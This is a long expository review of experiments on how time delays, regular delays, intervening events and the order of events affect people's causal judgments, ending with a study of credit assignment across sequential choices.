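Besides lower ratings, attribution shift predicts that as the delay grows, people will think the outcome less likely after the cause and more likely without it. Buehner and May (2009) tested this in *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams* by asking people for both probabilities.

In the first experiment, 23 volunteers watched films of a tank driving across a training range and over disks on the ground. An explosion followed 50% or 75% of the disks, after 0, 2 or 5 seconds. Because the volunteers only watched, a longer delay could not reduce the amount of evidence they saw. They knew that unseen aircraft might also bomb the tank, although none did. One group read that the disks might be landmines, and the other that they might be sensors that launched a missile from several miles away. Both groups read that the disks might instead protect the tank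 by jamming the bombs' radar.

As the delay grew, the volunteers gave lower estimates of how likely an explosion was when the tank rolled over a disk and higher estimates of how likely it was when the tank did not, although disks caused every explosion. In three of the delayed conditions, people who had read the landmine story gave average ratings between −9 and −15, on a scale where −100 meant that the disks always prevented explosions. These averages are close to zero and come from few people, but they are negative, as attribution shift predicts.

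The sensor story worked for only some of the volunteers who read it. Those whose first film had a 5-second delay gave ratings close to the true contingency in every condition, but those who first saw immediate explosions disregarded the story and gave lower ratings when the explosion was delayed.

The people on whom the story worked rated the delayed disks as strong causes, yet like everyone else they estimated that explosions became less likely with a disk and more likely without one. Buehner and May suggest that people took the question literally, as asking whether explosions occurred while the tank was on a disk. That is plausible, but it weakens the main result, because a literal reading would produce the same estimates in everybody, whether or not they had misjudged what the disks did.

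The second experiment is easier to interpret. If people attribute late explosions to the aircraft, they should do so less after seeing that the aircraft have no effect. Some of the 23 new volunteers first watched the tank for a minute with no disks and no explosions. Among people whose first film had a delay, those who had seen this quiet minute rated disks with a 5-second delay as highly as disks with no delay. The quiet minute made no difference among people whose first film had immediate explosions. Each group in these comparisons had only about six people.

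### When an early effect looks wrong

None of these computer experiments showed that people distrust an effect that comes too early. A grenade cannot explode miles away at the instant it is fired, yet Buehner's participants rated this sequence as highly as a light bulb that lit immediately. He argues that this was sensible because they knew a computer controlled the display, where the button really did produce the explosions. The story could make a delay seem plausible but not necessary.

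In 2006, Buehner and McGregor used a physical apparatus in which people could see that the mechanism was slow. In two experiments, people judged the cause to be weaker when the effect came after a short delay than when it came after a long one. A shorter delay therefore does not always strengthen the impression of cause. The result is also hard to explain by forgetting, because a longer wait gives people more time to forget. Greville cites the work as evidence that a delay can help people identify a cause when an immediate result would not fit the mechanism they expect.

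Expectations about timing can also change what people conclude from written records. In a 2002 study, Hagmayer and Waldmann gave people yearly records of whether a community had taken a measure against mosquitoes and whether it had had a mosquito plague. Some people were told the measure was an insecticide, which should work within the year, and others that it was planting flowers to attract insects that eat mosquitoes, which should take longer. Both groups saw the same records, but they judged the measures differently because they compared the insecticide with mosquitoes in the same year and the flowers with mosquitoes in a later year.

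The choice of which years to match can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a community takes a measure in every odd-numbered year and has a plague in every even-numbered one. Someone who matches events within the same year finds a ΔP of −1 and concludes that the measure prevents plagues, while someone who matches each measure with the following year finds a ΔP of 1 and concludes that it causes them. Fading memory cannot explain the difference, because memory of the cause has no time to fade in a task like this.

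### Children and slow mechanisms

Two studies of children compared a cause that acts after a delay with a rival event that happens just before the outcome. In 1976, Mendelson and Shultz showed children aged about four and a half to seven and a half a box with two holes and a second box with a bell inside. According to Buehner, the bell rang 5 seconds after the experimenter dropped a marble into hole A, but nothing happened when he dropped one into hole B. When he dropped a marble into A and, 5 seconds later, another into B, the bell rang immediately.

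Hole A was the more likely cause of the ringing, because the bell rang every time a marble went into it. Children mostly chose A when a rubber tube joined the boxes. The tube gave them a reason to expect a delay, because a marble might have rolled down it to the bell. Without the tube, they mostly chose B, and the bell sometimes rang right after a marble went into that hole.

The experimenter rang the bell with a hidden foot switch, so the marbles never caused it to ring. Buehner objects that the children had to choose between A and B even if they suspected another cause. The tube's effect is still informative because the marbles and the ringing were the same for both groups, but the experiment cannot show how strongly the children believed their answers.

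Schlottmann used real mechanisms in a 1999 study of adults and children aged five to ten. A box contained one of two toys, each of which rang a bell when a ball fell on it. In one toy the ball tipped a seesaw and the bell rang at once, while in the other it rolled down a runway and the bell rang a few seconds later. Children of all ages learned how long each toy took and could tell from the timing of the bell which toy was in the box.

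Schlottmann then put the slow toy in the box, checked that the child knew this, and dropped a ball into the hole above it. A few seconds later she dropped a second ball into the other hole, and the bell rang immediately. Adults and older children said the first ball had rung the bell. The five- and seven-year-olds tended to choose the second ball, although they knew the toy was slow.

This was a singular judgment, about which ball rang the bell this time. The younger children had the general knowledge they needed and had used it correctly in simpler tasks, but Buehner suggests that they could not yet combine it with the strong impression made by a bell that rang straight after a ball dropped. So knowing that a cause is slow does not always stop people, at least young children, from choosing the most recent event as the cause.

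### The associative reply

According to associative theories, people form a mental link between cause and outcome that grows stronger each time the two occur together. A delay makes each pairing strengthen the link less. In the simplest version, beliefs about the mechanism don't affect the link, so the same events should lead to the same judgment whatever the cover story.

Defenders of these theories can reply that the harm done by a delay has always depended on the task. In experiments by John Garcia and colleagues in 1966, rats drank flavoured water, became ill 75 minutes later and still learned to avoid the flavour. The usual explanation is that evolution prepared animals to link tastes with illness. A similar explanation cannot work for the energy-saving bulb, because light switches are too recent for people to have evolved expectations about them.

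Even rats do not always learn better from shorter delays. In a 1995 study by Schafe, Sollars and Bernstein, rats failed to avoid a taste when illness followed it after 10 seconds, and learned to avoid it only when the gap was at least 15 minutes. Buehner regards this result as a serious challenge to the principle that pairings closer in time always produce stronger links.

Another reply is that people bring associations from earlier experience. This explains the order effects well, because people who have just used an immediate key have learned to expect keys to work immediately. It could also explain the effect of Buehner's warning, which came with five delayed flashes. Animals can learn how long the interval between two events is, as well as that the events go together, and people might do the same without thinking about mechanisms. But the grenade story changed how people judged identical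 events without any such practice.

Buehner and May grant that an associative theory can reproduce attribution shift if it includes a time limit beyond which an outcome strengthens the link with the background instead of the cause. The theory would still need to explain why a story about a sensor or a new type of bulb changes that limit. Buehner suggests that the two approaches may be compatible, with people using knowledge to decide which events to pair and then learning from the pairs by association.

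The theories differ most clearly on whether extra practice helps. If each delayed pairing strengthens the link a little, more pairings should gradually make up for the delay, but if people count late outcomes as evidence against the cause, more pairings should not help. In their third experiment with the tank, Buehner and May showed 24 volunteers films with 16, 24 or 32 disks. At a 5-second delay, more disks did not raise ratings, and in one group the average rating fell from 61 with 16 disks to 15 with 32.

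That fall was probably due more to the order of the films than to their length. People who started with a delay always saw the 16-disk film first, before they had seen any immediate explosions. People who began with immediate explosions did not improve with more disks either, so the experiment does not support the associative prediction. But people watched each film for less than six minutes, and the associative theories do not specify how much practice people would need.

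Marked trials can also test these theories, because they largely rule out miscounting. In 2003, Allan and colleagues used marked trials with a fixed contingency and found that people gave higher ratings when the delay matched their expectations. Miscounting is therefore unlikely to be the only way expectations affect judgments. People may also doubt a cause whose timing seems wrong, even when they count correctly. Allan and colleagues argued that an associative model could accommodate their results.

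Buehner's thesis includes a marked-trial experiment in which people had no prior expectations. In each 12-second period, a large or a small alien emerged from a crater, and a rocket might then launch. One alien was always followed by a launch if it appeared late in the period, close to the time of the launch, but only 30% of the time if it appeared early. The pattern was reversed for the other alien.

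The 24 students learned both patterns about equally well. For the alien that worked better late, they predicted 76 launches out of 100 after a late appearance and 47 after an early one. For the other alien, they predicted 50 after a late appearance and 72 after an early one. Closeness in time gave the alien that worked better late no advantage, so people can learn from the evidence alone that an event matters more when it comes earlier. Buehner concedes that the students may have been sorting the periods into two categories without thinking about causes.

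### Causal binding

Judgments of cause also affect how long a delay seems. Two events seem closer together in time when people think one caused the other, an effect that Buehner and Humphreys named *causal binding* in 2009. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute it to the way the brain plans a person's own movements, in which case it should occur only when people act. Others think the belief in a cause shortens the perceived interval.

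Either way, a delay in a key-press experiment may feel shorter than it is. Someone already convinced that the key works might feel a 4-second wait as slightly shorter than someone who doubts it would, and so more easily accept the flash as the key's effect. This could add to the difference between people who start with a delayed key and people who start with an immediate one, but Buehner did not ask his participants how long the delays seemed. When people cite the closeness of two events as evidence of a causal link, the events may also seem close partly because those people already believe in the link.

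## Experiments on regular delays and on timing shown in tables

People can also learn from the events themselves how long a cause takes to work, if the delay is similar each time. Greville describes two drivers, Dave and Jon, who often get stuck at slow traffic lights. A friend suggests that flashing their headlamps might make the lights change. Dave's lights change about 10 seconds after every flash, while Jon's sometimes change very quickly and sometimes take much longer. Dave decides that flashing works, and Jon decides that his lights run on a fixed programme.

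The lights would have changed eventually anyway, so the drivers learn nothing from the change alone. The steady delay persuades Dave, because it would be an odd coincidence if the flashing did nothing. Greville and Buehner call this steadiness *temporal predictability*, because someone who knows the delay can predict when the outcome will come. They expected people to judge a cause stronger when its delay is constant than when it varies around the same average.

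The opposite result was also plausible. Pigeons that can choose between two keys peck more at the one whose food comes after varying delays, and associative theories can explain why. Suppose that each pairing of cause and outcome strengthens the link between them by 1/(1 + delay in seconds), so that each extra second of delay reduces the gain by less than the second before it. Two pairings with a 2-second delay add 0.67 in total, while one with a 1-second delay and one with a 3-second delay add 0.75. If ratings reflect the strength of the link, varying delays should receive higher ratings than regular ones.

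Earlier evidence was limited. In 1983 Wasserman, Chatlosh and Neunaber found slightly lower ratings when trial length varied between 1, 3 and 5 seconds than when it was always 3 seconds, but the difference was not reliable. Accounts of a 2005 study by Vallée-Tourangeau, Murphy and Baker differ. Greville describes a similar small and unreliable difference, while Msetfi and colleagues write that varying the timing significantly lowered ratings of actions that did produce the outcome.

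### Constant and varying delays

*Temporal predictability facilitates causal learning* (Greville and Buehner, 2010) reports three experiments on regular delays, which Greville's thesis describes in full. People clicked a button on a screen, and each click had a 75% chance of making a triangle flash.

In one experiment, 31 students judged buttons with an average delay of 2 or 4 seconds. The delay was either constant or varied over a 4-second range, such as 2 to 6 seconds. Students' average rating of how far the button controlled the triangle was 52.7 when the delay was constant and 47.0 when it varied. This effect was small, accounting for about 10% of the variation in ratings by partial eta squared, compared with 41% for the length of the delay.

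Another experiment, with 60 students, used average delays of 3 or 6 seconds. The *spread*, meaning the gap between the shortest and longest possible delay, was 0 (constant), 3 (narrow) or 6 seconds (wide). With a 6-second average, for example, delays ranged from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds for the narrow spread and from 3 to 9 seconds for the wide one. Ratings averaged 57.1 for a constant delay, 49.2 for a narrow spread and 46.2 for a wide one. Ratings for the constant delay were reliably higher than for the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other.

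People learning a skill often progress faster when practice is uniform but do better in the end when it varies. To test whether ratings for varying delays would similarly catch up with more time, Greville and Buehner had 33 students rate buttons as causes after either two or four minutes. The students gave higher ratings overall to buttons with constant delays, and the extra time did not reliably change this difference, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest change.

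In all three experiments, people clicked about as often with varying delays as with constant ones, and about the same share of clicks worked, so the amount of evidence people collected does not explain the difference in ratings. Attribution shift with a fixed timeframe does not explain it either. Someone who looked for a flash only within 2 seconds of a click would catch about a third of the flashes whose delay varied from 0 to 6 seconds, but none that always came after 3 seconds. They would therefore rate the varying delay higher, but people rated the constant delay higher. People must have adjusted their timeframe to the delay or treated its steadiness as evidence in itself.

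The published article left out an experiment that found no reliable benefit from regular delays. Its 40 students judged the same six combinations of average delay and spread as the group of 60. With a 3-second average, ratings stayed at 66 or 67 whatever the spread. With a 6-second average, they fell from 61 to 56 to 49 as the spread widened, but the effect of spread across both delays was not significant. Greville suggests that the task was too easy, because the triangle never flashed unless the student clicked. For the group of 60, he had added rounds in which the button did nothing.

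His explanation fits poorly with a later experiment, described below, in which the triangle never flashed by itself and the spread had a large effect. More likely, the benefit is modest and some samples don't show it. The benefit may also depend on how often the cause works. When Greville had 23 students judge buttons that worked 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, a constant delay reliably raised ratings only for the 80% button. People have few chances to notice that a button's delay is steady if the button rarely works.

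### Watching instead of pressing

Someone testing a button can press it in a rhythm, such as three quick presses, and look for the same rhythm in the flashes, but someone who only watches has to wait for a useful pattern to occur. In *Temporal predictability enhances judgements of causality in elemental causal induction*, Greville and Buehner (2015) therefore tested whether a constant delay also helps people who watch. Participants saw an animated finger press the button and rated how well the button worked.

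For 33 students, the finger replayed the clicks of people from the 2010 research. For 32 others, it pressed at random moments, and the triangle also flashed by itself about once every 10 seconds. Another 25 students clicked the button themselves and then watched replays of their own rounds, with no hint that the clicks were their own.

| Task | Average delay | Constant | Spread of 3 seconds | Spread of 6 seconds |
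|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching another person's clicks | 3 seconds | 54.6 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| | 6 seconds | 54.5 | 45.7 | 37.6 |
| Watching random presses, with extra flashes | 3 seconds | 52.8 | 44.8 | 41.0 |
| | 6 seconds | 40.2 | 35.7 | 31.7 |
| Clicking | 3 seconds | 65.2 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| | 6 seconds | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.1 |
| Watching one's own clicks | 3 seconds | 60.2 | 53.0 | 46.1 |
| | 6 seconds | 58.2 | 50.8 | 48.8 |

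In every row, ratings fell as the spread of delays widened. Ratings from people who clicked did not differ reliably from those of people who watched. When the triangle never flashed by itself, a constant 6-second delay received higher ratings than a delay that varied from 0 to 6 seconds and averaged 3.

In those tasks, the length of the delay made no reliable difference. Greville and Buehner suggest that people rely less on closeness in time when no stray flashes hide the regularity. But the group of 40 students in the thesis also saw no stray flashes, and they rated the 6-second delay reliably lower than the 3-second one. The lack of a reliable difference in the earlier tasks may therefore be due to chance or to some other feature of those tasks.

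A final experiment with 29 students again included extra flashes, and the benefit of a constant delay narrowly missed significance (p = .055). When students clicked, a constant delay raised ratings by 14 points if the average delay was 6 seconds but by only 2 points if it was 3 seconds. When they watched, it raised ratings by 10 points at 3 seconds and by 2 at 6. Greville and Buehner could not explain this reversal, though they mention practice as one possibility. Extra flashes probably make a constant delay harder to notice, because when people credit a stray flash to the button, the delay looks irregular.

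### Picking the cause from several rivals

The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from Michael Young, who had helped to propose it. In 2005 Young, Rogers and Beckmann argued that people judge causes by how well they can predict when an effect will come, as well as whether it will. In 2009 Young and Nguyen tested the idea in a video game. Players met groups of three orcs firing crossbows at a building and had to find and shoot the only one whose shots exploded. The explosion came an average of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds after the shot, and the delay was either constant or varied by up to 25% or 50%.

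In *Choosing among Causal Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Young, 2009), varying the delay had little effect when delays were short but improved accuracy at 2 seconds. Greville adds that the improvement seemed limited to men. With a constant long delay, accuracy sometimes fell below 20%, while guessing among three orcs would give 33%, so players were following a rule that misled them.

Young concluded that players looked back from each explosion to see which orc had fired last. Each orc fired at a random moment in every 4-second cycle, so another orc often fired between the guilty orc's shot and its explosion. He calculated that, with a single rival, the guilty orc would be the last to fire before 83% of explosions at a delay of 0.5 seconds, 67% at 1 second and 34% at 2 seconds. A second rival would lower these figures. If the delay varies, some explosions come soon after the guilty orc's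 shot, and the player has a better chance of picking the right orc from those.

Greville suspected that the 3D world had distracted players from the constant delays, so he replaced the orcs with three buttons on a plain screen, pressed by pointing hands, and kept the timing of the game. Two experiments of this kind found no advantage for constant delays, so distraction does not seem to be why the game showed none. The advantage for varying delays did not reappear either.

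Regular delays can still help when there are several candidate causes. In a 2010 experiment by Lagnado and Speekenbrink, people judged which features of a bacterium caused stomach cramps, and they rated the true cause higher when its delay varied less. The features all appeared together, so none was closer in time to the cramps than another. In the orc game, by contrast, a rival could fire during the delay. Steady delays seem to help people judge a cause, but not enough to stop them from blaming the most recent event.

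### Steady intervals and causal structure

Steady intervals can also help people work out how several events are connected. Suppose that light A comes on 1, 2 or 3 seconds after someone presses a switch, and light B comes on later. If B always follows A by 2 seconds, A probably turns on B, an arrangement called a *chain*. If B always comes on 4 seconds after the press, regardless of when A comes on, the switch probably turns on both lights, an arrangement called a *fork*. The two cases have the same order of events and the same average times, with A at 2 seconds and B at 4, and differ only in which interval stays constant.

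In *Time in Causal Structure Learning*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) showed people clips of a device whose three parts always became active in the same order, and asked them to choose between a chain and a fork. Participants knew that causes never failed, so there was no contingency to learn from, but they could still judge the structure accurately from how much the intervals varied.

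In another of the paper's experiments, the order of events could vary and people considered a wider range of structures. A statistical model predicted their choices well by ruling out structures that contradicted the order, then favouring those in which the delays between causally linked parts were similar each time. Valentin, Bramley and Lucas extended the approach to hidden causes in *Learning Hidden Causal Structure from Temporal Data*. In three experiments, people could use only timing to attribute events to links among them or to an unseen common cause.

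Later work by Bramley and others also let people intervene on the device. According to the summary in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, people relied more on the delays they expected when they expected those delays to be reliable. Knowing that a cause takes about 4 seconds to produce its effect is more useful if it never takes 1 second or 10 seconds.

### Timing in tables

In a 2007 study, Greville and Buehner showed people tables instead of having them press buttons. In each case, people compared 40 samples of bacteria that had received a treatment on day 0 with 40 that had not. Each row was a sample, and each column was one of the next five days. An X marked the day a sample died, so the tables showed both how many samples died and when. Deaths among the untreated samples were spread randomly over the five days. Depending on the case, deaths among the treated samples clustered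 near day 1, clustered near day 5 or were also spread randomly.

*A Causal Power Approach to Learning with Rates* (Buehner, 2006) gives the average ratings from two experiments, with 38 and 35 people. The original scale ran from −100 (strongly promotes) to 100 (strongly prevents). The table here reverses the signs, so a positive rating means people thought the treatment caused deaths.

| Deaths, treated / untreated | ΔP | Early deaths (38 people) | Late deaths (38 people) | Early deaths (35 people) | Late deaths (35 people) |
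|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% | 0.25 | 27 | 9 | 47 | 11 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.50 | 48 | 7 | 79 | 33 |
| 100% / 25% | 0.75 | 68 | 27 | 90 | 53 |
| 25% / 25% | 0 | 9 | −18 | 1 | −22 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 9 | −16 | 25 | −13 |
| 75% / 75% | 0 | 27 | −22 | 36 | −23 |
| 100% / 100% | 0 | 27 | −23 | 45 | −26 |

At every level of contingency, people gave higher ratings when the deaths came early. Among the 38 people, a treatment that raised deaths from 25% to 50% and acted early received the same rating as one that raised them from 25% to 100% and acted late. When the treatment made no difference to the number of deaths, people tended to think that it caused deaths if the deaths came early and prevented deaths if they came late. If the deaths came at random in both groups, average ratings were within 10 points of zero.

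The tables left people nothing to remember or match up, so neither fading memory nor miscounting can easily explain these results.

Using timing in this way can be reasonable. Buehner gives the example of George, whose morning headaches always fade by noon but fade by mid-morning if he takes aspirin. Someone who records only whether each day's headache went away will find that aspirin does nothing, even though it ends the headaches sooner. The same reasoning applies to the bacteria. A sample that dies on day 1 is dead for all five days of the study, while one that dies on day 5 is dead for only one. When every sample in both groups died, the treated group with early deaths had 160 days of death in total and the untreated group had 120. ΔP is zero here, and causal power is undefined because every untreated sample died, so neither measure reflects the difference.

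Anderson and Sheu reported a similar result in 1995 with a button that only made outcomes come earlier or later. But each round lasted a fixed time, so a button that made outcomes come earlier also produced more of them, and higher ratings were accurate based on the number of outcomes alone. The tables did not have this problem, because each sample could die only once and the number of deaths stayed the same when their timing changed.

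The low ratings for treatments that killed many bacteria late are harder to justify. When all the treated samples died and only a quarter of the untreated ones did, the treatment killed about 30 samples that would otherwise have survived the five days, whether it acted early or late. Yet ratings were about 40 points lower when it acted late. Some people may have assumed that the remaining untreated samples would die soon after day 5, so the treatment only made the deaths happen sooner. Others may have given a slow cause less credit even though they could see its full effect.

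## Experiments in which several events could explain one outcome

The bacteria tables showed one treatment and at most one death per sample, with no other events in between. In everyday life, a long delay usually leaves time for other things to happen, like the dinner and coffee that came between the new food and the stomach ache. Bramley and colleagues note that this gives people a sound reason to be wary of slow causes. All else being equal, the longer the gap, the more likely it is that something else happened that could have produced the outcome.

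When causal ratings fall with delay, the reason may be time itself or *intervening events*, which are other possible causes that occur between the action and the outcome. Most key-press experiments cannot separate the two, because a longer delay also gives people more time to press again, and each extra press is another possible cause of the next flash.

### A slow, reliable cause against a fast, unreliable one

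Buehner and McGregor (2009), in *Contingency and Contiguity Trade-Offs in Causal Induction*, tested whether people care more about how reliably a cause works or how quickly. Students watched a "stargate" in the middle of a screen, with a UFO near each corner. Now and then a UFO sent out a signal, and sometimes the gate opened for half a second. Students had to work out which UFO was most successful at opening it. They had no experience of stargates, so, unlike with a light switch, they had no reason to expect a particular delay.

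Only two of the four UFOs had any effect. The reliable one opened the gate after 75% or 100% of its signals, and the fast one after 25%, 50% or 75%, always less often than the reliable one. The fast UFO took 0.5 seconds to open the gate, and the reliable one took between 0.5 and 2 seconds, depending on the round. The gate never opened by itself. Each round ran 64 short sequences together, so students saw one continuous stream of events. At the end of the round, they chose which UFO they would make signal to open the gate if they could pick only one.

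The first experiment had 99 students. Another 65 then did the same task with delays of 2.5 to 4 seconds for the reliable UFO. The table combines the five pairs of success rates.

| Delay of the reliable UFO | Students | Chose the reliable UFO | Chose the fast UFO | Chose a useless UFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 99 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 1 second | 99 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 seconds | 99 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
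| 2 seconds | 99 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65 | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| 3.25 seconds | 65 | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| 4 seconds | 65 | 51% | 42% | 8% |

Most students preferred the reliable UFO up to a delay of 2.5 seconds. At 3.25 and 4 seconds, the difference in popularity between the two UFOs was not significant. The fast UFO was never more popular than the reliable one overall.

The change near 2.5 seconds is an average across pairs of success rates, and the results differed greatly between pairs. At 4 seconds, 77% of students still chose the more reliable UFO when it always worked and the faster UFO worked 25% of the time. When the more reliable UFO worked only 75% of the time against the same 25%, 23% chose it and 62% chose the faster one. Each of these groups had about 13 students, so the percentages are rough, but the delay people will tolerate seems to depend on how much more reliable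 the slower cause is.

Buehner and McGregor also checked that delay could affect choices in their task. In one experiment, 93 students saw two working UFOs with the same success rate. When both took half a second, 51% of students chose one and 41% the other, which is not a reliable difference. When the first took 2 seconds instead, its share fell to 25%, and 68% chose the faster one. So students used the delays to choose when the success rates were equal. In another experiment, with 60 students, the fast UFO opened the gate instantly, but most students still preferred the reliable one, by 78% to 18% when the reliable one took half a second and by 63% to 33% when it took 2 seconds.

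But the question may have led students to favour reliability. A student with only one signal to open the gate has little reason to care about a second's wait. Buehner and McGregor expected that students would choose the fast UFO more often if they had to escape from an approaching enemy. They point out that the instructions did not tell students to ignore speed, and they argue that students were asked which UFO was the strongest cause, not which was the most useful. A farmer choosing between a crop that almost certainly yields once a year and one that might yield every three months has to weigh usefulness as well as causal strength.

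Another 46 students rated every UFO from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between them. The reliable UFO received higher ratings at nearly every delay up to 2 seconds. The exception was the group that compared success rates of 75% and 50%, which rated the two UFOs about equally once the delay passed 1 second. The scale had its own bias towards reliability, because its labels defined 0 as a UFO that never succeeded, 50 as one that sometimes did and 100 as one that always did. A student who thought that slowness made a UFO a weaker cause had no clear way to show this in the rating.

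These experiments also leave open whether the delay itself made the slow but reliable UFO less attractive. Buehner and McGregor acknowledge that with a long delay, the fast UFO often signalled between the reliable UFO's signal and the opening of the gate. When both UFOs signalled in the same sequence, each did so at a random moment within the same 5 seconds. The fast UFO's signal would therefore fall in that gap about 10% of the time when the reliable UFO took half a second to open the gate, 32% when it took 2 seconds and 48% when it took 4. Students who credited each opening to the latest signal would have credited more of the reliable UFO's successes to the fast one as the delay grew. They may therefore have cared only about reliability but miscounted how often each UFO opened the gate.

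### Longer delays without more rivals

David Lagnado and Maarten Speekenbrink's 2010 paper includes both their experiment on bacteria and stomach cramps and one that separated the effect of delay from the effect of intervening events. Pacer and Griffiths (2015) describe the second experiment's design in *Upsetting the contingency table*. Twenty people watched animations of earthquakes and three kinds of seismic wave, only one of which caused the earthquakes, and tried to find out which waves caused them.

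*Rational Causal Induction From Events in Time* (Gong, Pacer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants watched animations of three kinds of wave, one of which caused earthquakes. Each kind occurred 10 times per animation. The true cause produced an earthquake 80% of the time, after a delay of about 3 seconds in some animations and about 6 seconds in others. Four more earthquakes happened at random moments. The experimenters also varied how often a wave that didn't cause earthquakes fell between the true cause and its earthquake, from about 35% of the time to about 65%. Each participant saw all four combinations. After each animation, they rated every kind of wave from 0 to 10, then divided 100 points among the three.

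People gave the true cause higher ratings than the other two waves. Their ratings depended on how often a wave that had no effect came between the true cause and the outcome, but doubling the delay made no reliable difference. Both kinds of rating showed the same pattern. This is the most direct evidence that intervening events cause much of the impairment in causal judgment usually attributed to delay.

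Gong and colleagues calculated that a statistically ideal learner would find the slow cause slightly easier to identify, for two reasons. The animations lasted 318 seconds on average when the delay was long and 169 seconds when it was short, so the four random earthquakes were spread more thinly among those caused by waves. The delay also varied by about a tenth of a second in both cases, which is a smaller share of 6 seconds than of 3. The participants did not clearly show this advantage. Perhaps they missed it, or perhaps a small negative effect of the delay cancelled it out, and a study of 20 people is too small to distinguish these explanations.

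The longer animations were probably needed to keep the number of rival events during the delay the same. Each animation contained 20 useless waves, so one came about every 8 seconds in the short animations and every 16 seconds in the long ones. If these waves had occurred at random, at least one would have fallen within the delay about 30% of the time in both, because the delay and the gaps between waves were each roughly twice as long in the long animations. (Timescale invariance, which the mathematical models of delay have to explain, applies when delays and gaps are stretched together in this way.) Outside the laboratory, someone who waits twice as long for a result will usually see about twice as many other events in the meantime.

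The earthquake experiment also doesn't show that delay has no effect when there is only one candidate cause. In the key-press study by Mutter and colleagues, a person could press only once per trial and nothing else happened during the wait, but ratings were still lower after 4 seconds than after 1. People expect a computer key to work at once, while participants in the earthquake experiment may have had no such expectation about seismic waves. Intervening events therefore explain much of the effect of delay when there are several candidate causes, and expectations or memory explain some of it in other situations.

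### When the order of events contradicts the statistics

People often chose the gate's reliable cause even when a rival acted faster. Reliability influenced judgments much less in an experiment on computer viruses that Lagnado and Steven Sloman published in 2006, where it conflicted with the order of events. As Gong and colleagues describe it, participants watched 100 clips of a virus spreading among four computers, A, B, C and D, and judged which computers were connected. They knew that a connection passed on the virus 80% of the time and that a computer could catch it only from another computer. They also knew that an infection might not show until some time after a computer caught it, so a computer that showed the virus late might have caught it early.

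In every condition, A passed the virus to B, and B passed it to both C and D. The experimenters changed only the order in which infections appeared on screen. In one condition, half of the clips showed the virus in A, then D, then C, then B. People who saw these clips tended to conclude that the virus went from A to D to C to B.

The other clips contradicted this conclusion, because they showed the virus only in A and B, in A, B and C, or in A, B and D. If B could catch the virus only through D and C, it could not have been infected while either of them was clean. The clips also showed that C and D never had the virus unless B did, which is what the true network would produce. People had enough evidence to find the right answer and had been given a reason to distrust the order, but they mostly followed it.

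Other research by Lagnado and Sloman's group and by others has reached similar conclusions. Bramley and colleagues write that when timing and statistics conflicted in experiments, people tended to rely on timing, and that they often keep using it after being told to ignore it. *The order of things* (2014) reports that people follow the order of events even when it conflicts with the results of interventions, in which someone changes one part of a system and watches what happens to the rest. *An Introduction to Time and Causality* describes the virus study as a case in which warning people about delays may not be enough to prevent errors.

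The stargate and virus experiments tested different things, so the stargate result is not necessarily an exception. Both working UFOs signalled before the gate opened, so the order of events ruled out neither, and students only had to decide how much a second or two mattered. In the virus experiment, the order in which computers appeared to be infected seemed to rule out the true answer, because B could not have infected C and D if it caught the virus last. The statistics were also harder to use in the virus experiment. Counting how often the gate opens after one UFO's signal is fairly easy, but finding the true network means noticing which combinations of infected computers never occur in 100 clips.

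An AI agent's work could mislead people in a similar way, because an early mistake may become visible only after several correct steps.

### Several choices and one result

Sometimes the possible causes are all a person's own choices. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* uses the example of a cook whose guest praises the dinner. If the guest says "The seasoning was perfect", the cook knows what to repeat, but "great dinner!" could refer to any of the steps. Psychologists and computer scientists use the term *credit assignment problem* for the difficulty of working out which earlier choices deserve credit for a single result at the end.

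Fu and Anderson (2006), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem*, studied which choices people learn first. They considered two ways of learning. In deliberate learning, people remember their choices, track which ones led to success and can say afterwards what they learned. The other way works without awareness and resembles *reinforcement learning*, in which each success or failure adjusts the value of the choice just before it, and that value then passes back to earlier choices.

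For example, suppose someone chooses red and then yellow, and succeeds every time. Each choice starts with a value of 0, a success is worth 1, and each round moves a choice's value halfway towards the value of whatever came next. After the first round, yellow has a value of 0.5, but red is still at 0 because yellow had no value when red was chosen. In the second round, red rises to 0.25, halfway towards yellow's earlier value of 0.5, and yellow rises to 0.75. By the third round, red is at 0.5 and yellow at 0.875. The earlier choice gains credit, but always later than the choice just before the success. In this simplest version, the first of ten choices would gain nothing until the tenth round.

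Fu and Anderson turned this into a game with two choices per round. The player started in a room and picked one of two colours, such as red or blue, which led to one of two other rooms. There the player picked between two more colours, such as yellow and green, and reached either an exit or a dead end. Every link was probabilistic.

| Choice | What followed |
|---|---|
| Red in the first room | 80% to room 2, 20% to room 3 |
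| Blue in the first room | 20% to room 2, 80% to room 3 |
| Yellow in room 2 | exit 60% of the time |
| Green in room 2 | exit 40% of the time |
| Yellow in room 3 | exit 20% of the time |
| Green in room 3 | exit 40% of the time |

Red is the better first choice, but the better second choice depends on the room. Players who choose at random in the second room reach the exit 46% of the time after red and 34% of the time after blue. If the first choice is random, yellow and green each succeed 40% of the time. A person who learns deliberately, by keeping a rough count, should therefore improve at the first choice sooner. Someone learning by reinforcement should improve at the second choice sooner because it comes right before the result, but only if they can tell which room they are in.

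In the experiment, 48 people each played 200 rounds. Half of them also listened to a stream of spoken digits and pressed a key whenever a digit matched the one two places before it. This task was meant to keep their memory too busy for deliberate learning. Half of each group saw a different object in each of the two later rooms, for example a computer in one and a telephone in the other. The rest saw no objects and could tell which room they were in only by working it out from what they remembered.

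Afterwards, people wrote down which colours they thought were better. Those who named the right colour in all three rooms counted as aware of what they had learned. Of the 24 people who had only the game to attend to, 16 were aware, compared with 3 of the 24 who also had the digits. Aware players learned the first choice faster than the second, with or without the objects. Unaware players who had seen the objects learned the second choice faster than the first, and by the end they did better than chance at both. Unaware players who had not seen the objects never did better than chance at either.

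People can credit an earlier choice for a later outcome without knowing it, but they seem to need cues in their surroundings that distinguish one later situation from another. When every later room looked the same, the players could not learn that yellow was good in one room and bad in the other, so the good second room gained no value that they could credit to red.

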